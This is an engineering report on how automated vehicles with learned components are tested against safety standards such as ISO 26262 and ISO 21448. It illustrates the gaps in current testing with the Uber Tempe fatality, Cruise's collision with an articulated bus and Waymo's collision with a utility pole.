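# Testing and Validating Automated Vehicles That Contain AI: What Current Methods Miss and How Engineering Practice Could Change

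## How vehicles are tested, and what changes when a component is learned

Automated vehicles are road vehicles in which software does some or all of the driving. For decades, carmakers have tested brakes, airbags and engine controllers by writing down what each part must do and checking that it does it. This method does not suit much of the software in an automated vehicle, because developers train that software on examples, such as labelled photographs of streets, and no document states in full what it will do with a new photograph. Safety engineers and regulators have worked for more than a decade on how to test such vehicles and how much testing is enough, but they have not agreed on an answer.

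### What the software does

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while it is on. The conventional design has four stages. Perception turns the signals from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. Planning chooses a path and a speed, and control converts them into commands for the steering, motor and brakes. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and a critic of current testing, instead described three parts (perception, planning and actuation) to the podcast The Deep View, and warned that even this was a gross oversimplification.

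A learned component is a part of the software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than rules that engineers wrote. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019), written by three employees of the Japanese car-parts supplier DENSO, describes a system with learned components for perception and planning and ordinary algorithms for control. Some newer vehicles instead use an end-to-end model, a single trained model that turns sensor data into a driving path or commands without separately specified stages.

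Driver assistance can look like automated driving from the passenger seat, but a human remains responsible for watching the road. The usual scale of automation, reproduced in the international standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), runs from Level 0 to Level 5. At Levels 1 and 2, the system steers, brakes or does both while the driver monitors the road. At Level 3, the system does the monitoring, but a person must be ready to take over. At Level 4, the system must also bring the vehicle to safety when something goes wrong, and at Level 5 it can do all this anywhere. Systems at Levels 1 to 4 have an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions they are designed for. An ODD might be dry motorways in daylight.

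If a Level 2 system fails to detect a stopped lorry, an attentive driver may still brake. A Level 4 taxi has no such driver, so its developers have to test for everything the driver would have caught.

### The V-model, with automatic braking as the example

Automatic emergency braking is a convenient example to follow through the testing process because it is a small, common function. The human still drives, and the car brakes by itself only when a collision is imminent. By December 2026 carmakers had fitted the function to nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds sold in the United States, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) announcement *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026).

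The V-model is a development process that pairs each level of specification with a level of testing. In the V-shaped diagram that gives it its name, specifications run down the left arm from general to detailed, code sits at the bottom, and tests run up the right arm from detailed to general. ISO 26262, the car industry's main safety standard for electronics, uses the V-model as its reference process. Its 2018 edition, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, sets out the software stages in order.

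Engineers start with a hazard analysis, before any software exists. For automatic braking, the two obvious hazards are that the car fails to brake for somebody, or that it brakes hard for nothing and the car behind runs into it. Engineers rate each hazard by how often the situation arises, how well the driver could control it and how bad the injuries would be (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018, *Safely Entering the Deep*). They combine the ratings into an integrity level from A to D, where D requires the strictest development methods.

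Next, the engineers set the requirements. For example, the US braking standard, published in eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, requires the system to work at any forward speed above 10 km/h and below 145 km/h when a collision with the vehicle ahead is imminent. Testers can check this on a track with a speedometer. The engineers then divide the software into modules. One might detect objects, another calculate the time to collision, and a third decide whether to brake. Finally, they specify each unit. The time to collision is the distance divided by the closing speed, so a car 30 metres from a stationary vehicle and approaching at 15 metres per second has two seconds.

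Testing then moves back up the arm, starting with individual functions. A tester gives the time-to-collision function a distance of 30 and a closing speed of 15 and expects 2, then tries a closing speed of zero to check that the code doesn't divide by zero. Engineers also measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests have exercised. Parasoft, which sells testing tools, describes the usual grades. Statement coverage requires the tests to run every statement, and branch coverage requires them to take every branch. The most demanding grade, modified condition/decision coverage, requires them to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Integration tests then check whether the modules work together, for example whether the detector sends values in metres to a module that expects metres. At the top of the arm, engineers test the complete software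 against the safety requirements and then drive the car at a target.

When a test fails, the engineers know which specification to check the result against. They can also trace any line of code to a requirement and from there to a hazard, and an outside assessor needs to see those links.

Most of this is verification, which means checking that a system meets its written requirements. Validation means checking that a system is safe and fit for its purpose in real use, including where the requirements were wrong or incomplete. Suppose a car passes every braking test between 10 and 145 km/h but also brakes hard whenever it approaches a steel bridge. If no requirement covers bridges, verification will not reveal the problem, and somebody has to drive the car under a steel bridge to find it.

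### Hazards without a fault

ISO 26262 covers faults such as a failed chip, a broken wire or a programming mistake. It defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning behaviour of the electronics. The steel-bridge car has no malfunction in this sense, because every part meets its specification. ISO points out that the series starts from the assumption that the intended function is safe.

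ISO 21448, whose first full edition came out in June 2022, covers what that assumption leaves out. It deals with the "safety of the intended functionality" and names machine learning as a technology to which it particularly applies. A hazard can come from a gap in the specification (the designers never considered an uncommon road sign) or from a performance limit (the camera cannot resolve a dark object at 80 metres). Either weakness stays harmless until the vehicle meets a triggering condition, a circumstance in the environment that leads the system into hazardous behaviour. In ISO's own example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle, and the weakness is the classifier's poor accuracy.

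The standard sorts all scenarios into four areas. The braking examples in this table are illustrations.

| Area | Example for automatic braking | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Known, safe | Stationary car, dry road, daylight | Keeps testing it after each change |
| Known, hazardous | Pedestrian in dark clothes at night | Improves the system or restricts its use |
| Unknown, hazardous | A condition nobody has thought of, in which the car fails to brake | Searches for it |
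| Unknown, safe | A condition nobody has thought of, which the car handles | Nothing in particular |

*Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) describes a process in which hazard identification moves a scenario from unknown to known, and mitigation then makes it safe. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a worked safety argument for a learned pedestrian-braking component, uses verification to cover the known hazardous scenarios and validation to search for unknown ones. The standard's 2022 edition added a clause on monitoring vehicles after customers start using them.

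The sizes of the four areas do not measure progress. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points to a remark in the standard that size represents the number of scenarios, not their risk. A team can move a thousand rare scenarios from unknown to known and still miss one that occurs every week. The standard therefore calls for statistical evidence for the unknown areas, though such evidence has severe limits.

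ISO's page for *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) lists that edition as due for revision. A newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles.

### Where a neural network breaks the procedure

Suppose only the object-detecting module in the braking system is replaced with a neural network, a program whose output depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the examples. The first problem is with the specification, on the left arm of the V.

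Time to collision can be specified in one line, but "pedestrian" cannot, because people use wheelchairs, carry sofas, crouch to tie their shoes and wear costumes. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) build on work by Spanfelner and colleagues to argue that recognising a pedestrian may be impossible to specify even in principle, because human categories rest partly on examples, not just on rules. They do not conclude that learned components should be kept out of cars. If rules cannot capture the category, a rule-based program will not recognise it well either, and learning may be the only way to build the function. Engineers can still write partial specifications, and the paper gives the example that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, which lets them reject some false detections.

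Regulators avoid the difficulty by specifying an object instead of a category. Under the federal test rules, which CustomsMobile reprints, the adult "pedestrian" is a mannequin with the appearance and radar signature of an adult. This makes the test repeatable, but a pass is strictly evidence of how the vehicle responds to mannequins, not to people.

Instead of a specification, developers have a set of training data, which is necessarily incomplete. They normally hold back part of the data for testing. Kuwajima and colleagues point out that both parts come from the same source, so a good score shows that the network can handle more data of the same kind, but not how closely that data resembles conditions on the road. They propose specifying the test data first. In an illustrative table, 40% of the images show fine weather by day, 30% fine weather by night, 20% rain by day and 10% rain by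 night. Each condition has a required accuracy, such as recognising 90% of pedestrians on a fine day and 85% on a fine night. Engineers can verify this requirement, but it limits only how many pedestrians the network may miss, so the network would still pass if the missed 10% were all people in wheelchairs.

Hazards also become harder to trace through the software. When an ordinary program brakes too late, an assessor can trace the hazard to a requirement, a module and a line of code. With a neural network, the assessor can trace it only as far as the module. Borg and colleagues note that a large network may have hundreds of millions of weights, which an inspector cannot review like source code. According to Salay and colleagues, even where researchers can identify parts of a trained model with distinct functions, retraining on slightly different data can rearrange those parts. Assessors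 can still link a hazard to the requirement "identify pedestrians" and to a written requirement on what the training data must contain.

Code coverage fails for a neural network because a handful of images can bring statement coverage close to 100%. The code that runs a typical network is a short program that multiplies and adds, and it executes nearly the same statements whether the picture shows a child or an empty road. Exercising every branch of an ordinary program exercises every decision, but a network's decisions are in its weights, and high code coverage is almost no evidence that those have been tested. Some researchers instead measure how many situations a test set covers. Kuwajima and colleagues cite a catalogue of 1,469 hazards for computer vision, any of which a test set can include or omit.

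When a programmer corrects the time-to-collision function, the detector's code stays the same, so the team can concentrate its new tests on the correction and whatever depends on it. But retraining a network to recognise one more kind of object can shift any of its weights, which can change how it responds to objects it used to recognise. Salay and colleagues add that training can produce a different result even with the same data, because the procedure may settle on any of several solutions. This makes it hard to reuse an earlier safety assessment. Kuwajima and colleagues want developers to store the training data, the settings and the random seeds (the numbers that start the random-number generator) so that they can reproduce a training run. These records help, but reproducing the old network does not show how the new one behaves.

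Salay and colleagues went through the 34 techniques that the first edition of ISO 26262 listed for individual software units and found that about 40% did not apply to learned components at all. Some of these matter little, such as the rule against using a variable name twice. Techniques that treat the unit as a closed box, such as testing boundary values, still apply unchanged. But the percentage understates the loss, because the techniques that no longer apply include much of what lets an assessor look inside the unit. The Swedish carmakers and suppliers who met in six workshops with Borg and colleagues were more pessimistic, and the resulting paper concludes that ISO 26262 "largely contravenes the nature" of deep neural networks. To avoid relying on the network alone for safety, the paper proposes a "safety cage", a simple conventional program that monitors the system and steps in when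 it is about to leave the region that engineers consider safe.

### Blind spots, and whether neural networks are random

Cummings (2023), in *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications*, describes the difficulty as uncertainty from three sources. Engineers have always had to deal with the first two, which are the environment (rain, glare, a flooded road) and human behaviour inside and around the vehicle. The third is new and comes from the AI itself, in the form of what she calls blind spots. Cummings (2025), a keynote titled *Systems Engineering & Safety-Critical AI*, uses the same three sources.

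She uses the term loosely, at one point to mean variability. It is more useful to define an AI blind spot narrowly, as a condition in which a learned component performs badly and that its developers have not identified or tested. Poor performance in the dark, for example, is not a blind spot for automatic braking, because the problem is well known. In November 2026 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, proposed giving major carmakers until September 2031, two years longer than planned, to meet its braking standard. Preliminary tests of 2025 models had shown trouble at high speed and in low light, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Under ISO 21448, these are known hazardous scenarios, while blind spots belong among the unknown ones.

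The three sources also overlap, and most blind spots probably come from more than one of them. For example, a wet road that reflects headlights is part of the environment, and a human driver may hardly notice it, but it becomes dangerous if a network mistakes the reflections for vehicles.

Cummings also argues that AI needs new tests because it is "non-deterministic", whereas traditional methods assume software that performs the same way on every use. This is mostly wrong for the typical perception network. Developers freeze the weights once training ends. From then on the network is a fixed function, a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple curves with no random step, so the same image produces the same output. The usual exception is a tiny difference in the last digits. Graphics processors split long sums among many parallel units, and because computers round after each addition,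 the order of adding can change the result slightly. The word "probabilistic", which she also uses, can be confusing too. A network's score of 0.83 for "pedestrian" looks like a probability, but the network will produce the same score each time it gets the same image.

On the road, an image-recognition network never receives the same image twice. When a car passes a crossing a second time, it may be half a metre further left, the sun has moved, and the camera noise is different. These networks can be extremely sensitive to such differences. Kuwajima and colleagues describe cases in which noise too slight for a person to notice leads a network to a confident wrong answer. If the car brakes when the score reaches 0.50, a change from 0.51 to 0.49 means it doesn't brake. To someone beside the test track, the car's behaviour would look random.

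Some systems do give different outputs for the same input. A planner may choose at random among several plausible paths, so its output varies between runs unless engineers fix the random seed. A system that keeps learning in service can also respond differently to the same input over time, which was part of the concern in a US Air Force study that Borg and colleagues summarise. In a complete vehicle, where many programs run at once, a camera frame that arrives a few milliseconds late can change what the next stage receives.

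The dispute matters in practice because a tester who believes that the network is random will repeat the same test many times. If the network is frozen and the simulator reproduces every pixel, a hundred identical runs reveal no more than one, so the tester should vary the light, distance and clothing instead. Determinism also helps after a failure, because engineers can replay the recorded sensor data and watch the network make the same mistake. Cummings is still right that one successful test is not enough, because the next input will differ slightly and nobody can say in advance which differences matter.

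### How much a clean record proves

Under ISO 21448 a developer can set a validation target, such as no hazardous behaviour during an endurance run of so many hours. The statistics behind such a target are short. Let $p$ be the probability that the system fails in one trial, and suppose the trials are independent. The probability of passing $n$ trials in a row is then $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, look for the $p$ at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

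$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

$$n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very nearly $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, if $n$ independent trials show no failure, the failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Sixty runs at a mannequin without a failure show only that, at that confidence, the car fails in fewer than about 5% of such runs. To show a rate below one hazardous event per million hours, a developer needs about three million hours without one. A single failure raises the bound to about $4.7/n$. The approximation is conservative when $n$ is small. With ten trials, it gives a bound of 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

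Each assumption is easy to violate with a learned component. Thirty video frames of the same pedestrian, captured in one second, are far from independent trials. The trials must also come from the same mix of conditions as real driving, or the bound holds only for the test conditions. And $p$ must stay constant while the trials accumulate. Retraining produces a new network with a new $p$, so strictly speaking the count of trials restarts at zero, although developers who release software every few weeks can hardly start over each time.

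Testing can miss rare conditions even when all the assumptions hold. If a condition occurs once in a million hours on average, there is about a 37% chance that a million hours of testing will never encounter it, but a large fleet will encounter it regularly.

In 2023 Cummings wrote that companies and government agencies generally recognised the need to adapt their tests to AI blind spots, but had made "little tangible progress". This was a little harsh, since ISO 21448 had appeared seven months earlier, though she did acknowledge narrow advances such as Waymo's published account of how it tests collision avoidance. People in the field have since made similar complaints. For *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), Liao, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners and researchers, and found them dissatisfied with the coverage of rare situations, the gap between simulation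 and road, and the criteria for when testing is complete. The sample is weak (5,200 emails brought 206 replies, many of them incomplete, and 59% of the final respondents worked at research institutes), and a survey shows only what testers worry about. Crashes and failures in service are better evidence of whether Cummings was right. For each one, we can ask at which step, from the first written requirement to the monitoring of cars already on the road, somebody could have caught the problem, and why nobody did.

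## Uber's fatal crash in Tempe in 2018: requirements that left out a pedestrian

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg (KPBS, 2019), a 49-year-old who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own ADS. The prototype ADS worked only on routes Uber had mapped in advance, and a safety driver sat behind the wheel to supervise it.

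The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate cars, had access to the data the car recorded. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives an unusually full account of an ADS failure. The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, and on that road the car could have stopped in 2.1 seconds.

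### The last six seconds

Uber's software first labeled each object as a vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its goal and its tracking history, which was the list of places where the sensors had already seen it. The goal depended on the label. For example, the software normally expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. It gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its tracking history.

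Herzberg was walking from left to right, and the car was in the right-hand lane at about 45 mph (72 km/h).

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Straight along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and straight along the left lane |
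| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Straight along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The software did not predict that the pedestrian would cross in front of the car until 1.2 seconds before impact. The radar had estimated her speed at the start, but the lidar then registered her as a new object with no known speed. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to pass her on the right, the side she was walking towards.

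By 1.2 seconds before impact, it was too late to steer around Herzberg, and stopping in time would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed. Uber had limited deceleration to 7 m/s², about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity, and limited how fast deceleration could increase to 5 m/s³. When avoiding a collision would exceed either limit, the software held back the brakes for one second, which Uber called action suppression. This gave the software time to check the hazard again or the safety driver time to take over, but the software did not alert the driver when the second began. Afterwards, it would brake to the limit only if that would prevent the collision altogether, which was no longer possible. With 0.2 seconds left, the software sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. The safety driver turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car struck Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked after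 the impact.

Removing the one-second delay would not have prevented the crash. The software let deceleration increase by only 5 m/s³, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach the limit of 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds gives an impact at about 35 mph even if the software had started braking immediately within these limits. The software needed to predict the pedestrian's path earlier to avoid the crash.

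### Pedestrians away from crossings

Uber's software could recognise pedestrians, but it assigned them the goal of crossing the road only when they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could still predict a pedestrian's path from her observed speed, as long as it kept classifying her as a pedestrian. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical annex to the investigation, states that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

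The annex also gives the missing goal as the reason the software never labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian, which is hard to follow. A missing goal explains a bad path prediction, but not why the software classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle from lidar data. The NTSB's main report treats the wrong label and the missing goal as separate limitations, which makes more sense.

Uber knew that people cross roads between crosswalks. Its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its safety drivers told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Uber had also trained those drivers on a closed course, using motorised dummies, to watch for people crossing away from a crosswalk. In the terms of ISO 21448, a pedestrian crossing there was a known hazardous scenario rather than an AI blind spot.

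The obvious test was to run the same kind of dummy across the same kind of course with the software driving. The software might have passed with a plain dummy by labelling it correctly throughout and projecting its path, so the dummy needed to be pushing a bicycle in the dark on a road without a crosswalk.

The NTSB does not describe Uber's own track tests of the software, so somebody may have tried an easier version. It does describe an organisation in which nobody was specifically responsible for such a test. Uber's unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also filled that role, without experience in safety management. The missing requirement is another likely reason, because verification alone would not have called for a test of something the requirements left out. The omission should have been caught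 in the hazard analysis.

### A label that kept changing

The wrong labels alone need not have caused Herzberg's death. A planner can detect that an object is moving steadily into the car's lane without identifying it as a bicycle or a pedestrian. But the software disregarded her earlier positions each time it changed her label, so the labeling errors led to errors in predicting her path. The NTSB does not explain how the classifier worked internally, though it discusses the system as one that depended on machine learning. Because learned classifiers are so sensitive, the engineers who wrote the prediction software should have expected unstable labels.

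An integration test would have exposed this. Engineers could have taken a recording of someone crossing a road, forced the person's label to change every half second, and checked whether the predicted path still crossed the road. The test needs no car or retraining, and a computer can repeat it for every software release.

The investigators do not say why Uber had not done this. One plausible explanation is that its engineers tested the two stages separately. A perception team that counts correct labels would record Herzberg as a few errors among many thousands of objects. A prediction team that tests with correct, stable labels would never see an object's history disappear. Both stages could pass their tests, with the prediction software working as specified.

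After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. It then ran the sensor data recorded in the crash through a September 2018 version. According to the NTSB annex, Uber reported that the new software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This evidence is limited because Uber ran the simulation itself, on a case its engineers already knew, after making many changes at once. The result shows that replaying recorded data was practical, but not which change mattered or how the software would handle a different pedestrian.

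### A safety driver who got no warning

Uber told its safety drivers to watch the road and the system, keep their hands hovering above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. It also required them to record unusual events on a tablet and banned them from using phones. The safety driver in Tempe had completed the three-week training and had driven this route 73 times with the software engaged.

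That night the safety operator's phone was streaming a television show. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up again with about one second left. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but its records show no interaction. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start braking and avoid the crash. It named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors.

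That order is defensible, but it can obscure how little the design helped the operator. People are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, and they get worse as it improves. The NTSB calls this automation complacency. Uber's alarm could not make up for this complacency, because the software sounded it only after determining that the braking it was allowed to use could not prevent the collision. An engineer could have found the problem on paper by adding a driver's reaction time to the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop, then comparing the total with how long before impact the alarm would sound.

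To test its safety drivers, Uber could have staged a hazard on a closed course after a long, uneventful drive and measured how quickly the driver braked. It also had evidence that was easier to get. Every car had a camera facing the driver, and between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber caught 18 safety drivers breaking the phone rule and dismissed nine of them. Yet supervisors rarely looked at the video unless somebody had reported a problem. About five months before the crash, Uber also stopped putting a second employee in each car, which it said allowed it to run more cars.

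Uber also switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, whenever Uber's software was driving. It did so because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road with its own system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These simulations assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling at about the 43 mph limit of Volvo's pedestrian function. A track test by Thatcham Research in Britain is more convincing, since it used a real Volvo XC90 at the correct speed and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

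### The latent functionality gap

In her 2023 paper on human-systems engineering, Cummings warned that overestimating what AI can do may leave a system with "latent functionality gaps", especially when humans oversee it. These are things the whole system needs to do but cannot, and ordinary operation does not reveal them.

In Tempe, the missing function was braking hard for a person at the last moment. Uber had turned off the Volvo system that could do this, and its own software could do it only within limits that were too tight for this case. The safety driver was supposed to fill the gap, so a list of functions would have shown nothing missing. But she was looking at her phone, and the car did not alert her in time.

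The gap could stay hidden because it mattered only when the software failed to predict a path while the safety driver was inattentive. In none of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents in automated mode had the Uber car hit a pedestrian, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber car. But by the rule of three, even 50,000 trips without hitting a pedestrian show only that the rate is below about one in 17,000 trips. That limit would apply to the software and its safety drivers together, and would be little evidence about the software alone.

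Cummings's emphasis on overestimated AI only partly fits the case. Uber introduced action suppression because it did not trust its software to tell real emergencies from false alarms, but it overestimated the person who was supposed to act during that second.

### What changed afterwards

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day and resumed in December 2018. Its revised software could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber also removed action suppression, let the car brake even when braking would only soften an impact, and raised the jerk limit, which caps how quickly braking can build up, from 5 to 20 m/s³. Uber left Volvo's emergency braking on after moving its own radars to another frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which braking command would take priority. Two employees now rode in each car, and a camera system sounded a chime and notified a supervisor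 when the driver looked away for several seconds.

Uber had suppressed the brakes because of false alarms, and it now reported no increase in them. But it was now testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so this result is weak evidence about false alarms at 45 mph.

The NTSB issued six recommendations. The table gives their status according to two NTSB web pages, *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* and *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, which the agency updated on 21 April 2026.

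| Addressed to | Recommendation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Require a safety self-assessment from anyone testing an ADS on public roads | Open, unacceptable response |
| NHTSA | Evaluate these assessments, including how developers monitor safety drivers | Open, unacceptable response |
| Arizona | Require an application with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive drivers | Open, awaiting response |
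| Arizona | Have experts review applications before granting a permit | Open, awaiting response |
| Association of state motor-vehicle administrators | Tell the states about the crash and encourage them to adopt the same two measures | Closed December 2020 |
| Uber | Complete a safety management system for its tests | Closed April 2024 |

The closing date for the recommendation to Uber is puzzling because Aurora, which took over Uber's unit, had described the recommendation as closed before that date. Aurora did so in an interview with Robert Sumwalt while he was still NTSB chairman, and said the recommendation had received the rare rating "Exceeds Recommended Action".

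NHTSA (2020) declined to make the assessments compulsory, replying that developers did not agree on how to judge such information and that voluntary disclosure was the quickest way to improve transparency and safety. The first point has some force, since the NTSB itself accepted that no standard measure of an ADS's perception existed. But a regulator can ask whether a company checks that its safety drivers are watching the road without such a measure. Voluntary disclosure had also produced few assessments. By the time of the NTSB's report, 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test with a driver in California alone. NHTSA's legal powers and staffing also limit what it can demand.

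The software in the car that killed Herzberg was an early prototype, and its faults in path prediction and braking are not evidence about the systems on the road in 2026. Driverless taxis don't rely on a safety driver, although the use of remote staff can raise related problems. Human supervision remains a problem in vehicles that still depend on it, including cars that customers buy. In 2026 the NTSB asked Ford to make BlueCruise, its Level 2 system, require automatic emergency braking to be engaged. It also asked for driver monitoring that adds up repeated short glances away from the road. The safety driver in Tempe looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash, and only seven of those glances lasted three seconds or more.

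## A bus, a utility pole and a pedestrian dummy: ordinary objects that testing missed

Uber's car in Tempe was a prototype with a safety driver on board. Five years later, Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had cars driving around San Francisco with nobody at the wheel, and on 23 March 2023 one of them ran into the back of a city bus. In May 2024 a driverless Waymo car in Phoenix drove into a wooden utility pole. Neither crash hurt anyone, and buses and poles are about as ordinary as objects on a street get. Both companies filed recall reports with NHTSA, which set out the conditions for each failure. (For a robotaxi, a recall can be just a software update that the company sends to its own fleet.)

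### The Cruise car and the articulated bus

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) describes a crash between a Cruise car and an articulated bus, which has a flexible joint between its front and rear sections. The bus pulled out of a stop in front of the car, whose software at first detected both sections. As the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section hid the front. The bus then slowed down, but the software calculated that the hidden front was still moving forward and that the rear would follow, so the car braked too late. It hit the bus at about 10 mph, according to Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*.

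Lidar measures where the back of the bus is now, but the planner also needs a prediction of where it will be in two seconds. Suppose the bus is moving at 5 metres per second and braking at 2 m/s², while the software predicts a constant speed. Even if the starting position is accurate, the predicted position will be 1 metre too far ahead after one second and 4 metres too far ahead after two. New measurements should correct this error, since they arrive many times a second and would have shown the gap closing. According to Cruise, however, the car responded to the predicted movement of the bus's unseen front rather than the actual movement of its rear.

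Cummings, who had been a senior safety adviser at NHTSA, gave a different explanation in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. She wrote that a faulty model had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of a normal bus and had rejected lidar data that located it correctly. She attributed this explanation to Cruise, but neither of Cruise's accounts mentions rejected lidar data. Cruise also wrote that the software had recognised that the bus could bend, which is hard to reconcile with a model that treated it as a normal bus.

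The part about lidar is still plausible. Tracking programs commonly compare each new measurement with the predicted one and give little weight to a measurement that is far off, because it is often noise or belongs to another object. When the prediction is wrong, they discount good data. Cummings may also have learned things at NHTSA that Cruise did not publish.

Cummings's explanation of the crash is less convincing. She presents it as an example of what she calls model drift, more often called concept drift, in which the relation between a model's inputs and the correct outputs changes over time, making its training data out of date. This could happen to a fleet that moves to a city with unfamiliar buses. But Cruise's cars met articulated buses in San Francisco every day, and there is no sign that the buses had changed. The company traced the fault to a software release of 12 January 2023,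 ten weeks before the crash. Earlier in the same article, Cummings lists the crash among examples of human error in coding, which fits the evidence better.

It is unclear whether a learned component was at fault. The assumption that the rear of a bus follows its front is true of real buses and looks like a rule an engineer would write. A learned classifier probably recognised the bus as articulated. If so, the classifier was right, and the mistake was in how the rest of the software used its output. Cruise had a fix on all 300 affected systems within two days. The fix may therefore have been a small change to a rule, but engineers can also withdraw a newly trained model that quickly.

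Cruise pointed out that its cars had driven over a million miles without a driver and had no other collision of this kind. Some of those miles came before the January release introduced the fault, so they are not evidence about it. Cruise's simulations are more informative. They showed that a similar crash was very unlikely even in similar conditions, because it depended on the positions of the two vehicles, the car's speed, and the bus braking within a few seconds of its front disappearing from view. Replaying one recorded encounter with a bus would therefore probably have missed the problem.

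Engineers could have tested the assumption directly by taking a recording of an articulated bus, deleting the front section from the sensor data, making the rear section stop at many different moments, and checking that the car braked each time. This resembles the integration test that Uber needed. Cruise could also have required the car to brake whenever the measured gap to an object in its lane was closing too fast, whatever the predicted path. A "safety cage" of the kind that Borg and colleagues proposed could enforce such a rule. The rule would cause more false alarms, which is the problem that led Uber to suppress its brakes.

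### The Waymo car and the utility pole

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car on its way to collect a passenger in Phoenix hit a pole at 8 mph as it started to pull over. The Robot Report describes an alley with wooden poles along both sides, at road level rather than on a kerb, and yellow stripes marking the path for vehicles.

In Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the company listed four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision:

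- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over beside it.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would react to and avoid.

Waymo does not define the damage score, but the name suggests an estimate of how much harm a collision with the object would do. Without such an estimate, an automated car would have to brake or swerve for every plastic bag. The pole's low score apparently allowed the planner to keep a path that ran into it.

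The map should have provided a second safeguard. A hard road edge in the map marks a limit, such as a kerb, that the car must not cross. The alley had no kerb and the map had no hard edge there, so the strip of ground where the poles stood counted as road. If the map had included the edge, the car would presumably have stayed clear of the pole even with the wrong score.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024) that the map contained no error, since the alley was drivable apart from the poles. He considered changing the map only a workaround. He is right that a car that can see a pole should not need a map to avoid it. But Waymo wrote that its update would ensure the map "meets Waymo specifications" near poles, which suggests that the old map did not meet a written requirement. If that requirement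 already existed, this was an ordinary failure of verification. A program could have searched the map for every pole without a road edge beside it and sent the list to the mapping team.

Koopman also suspected that the car could drive down the middle of the alley without trouble, and the list of conditions supports him. On that route the poles are never in the intended path, so an error in their score would have no effect. A thousand clean trips down the alley would not have tested stopping in it. The rule of three would give a reassuringly low upper bound on the failure rate, but only for driving through. Because of the last condition, even a test of pullovers could miss the fault. If a rubbish bin stood next to the pole, the car might steer away from the bin and pass the test.

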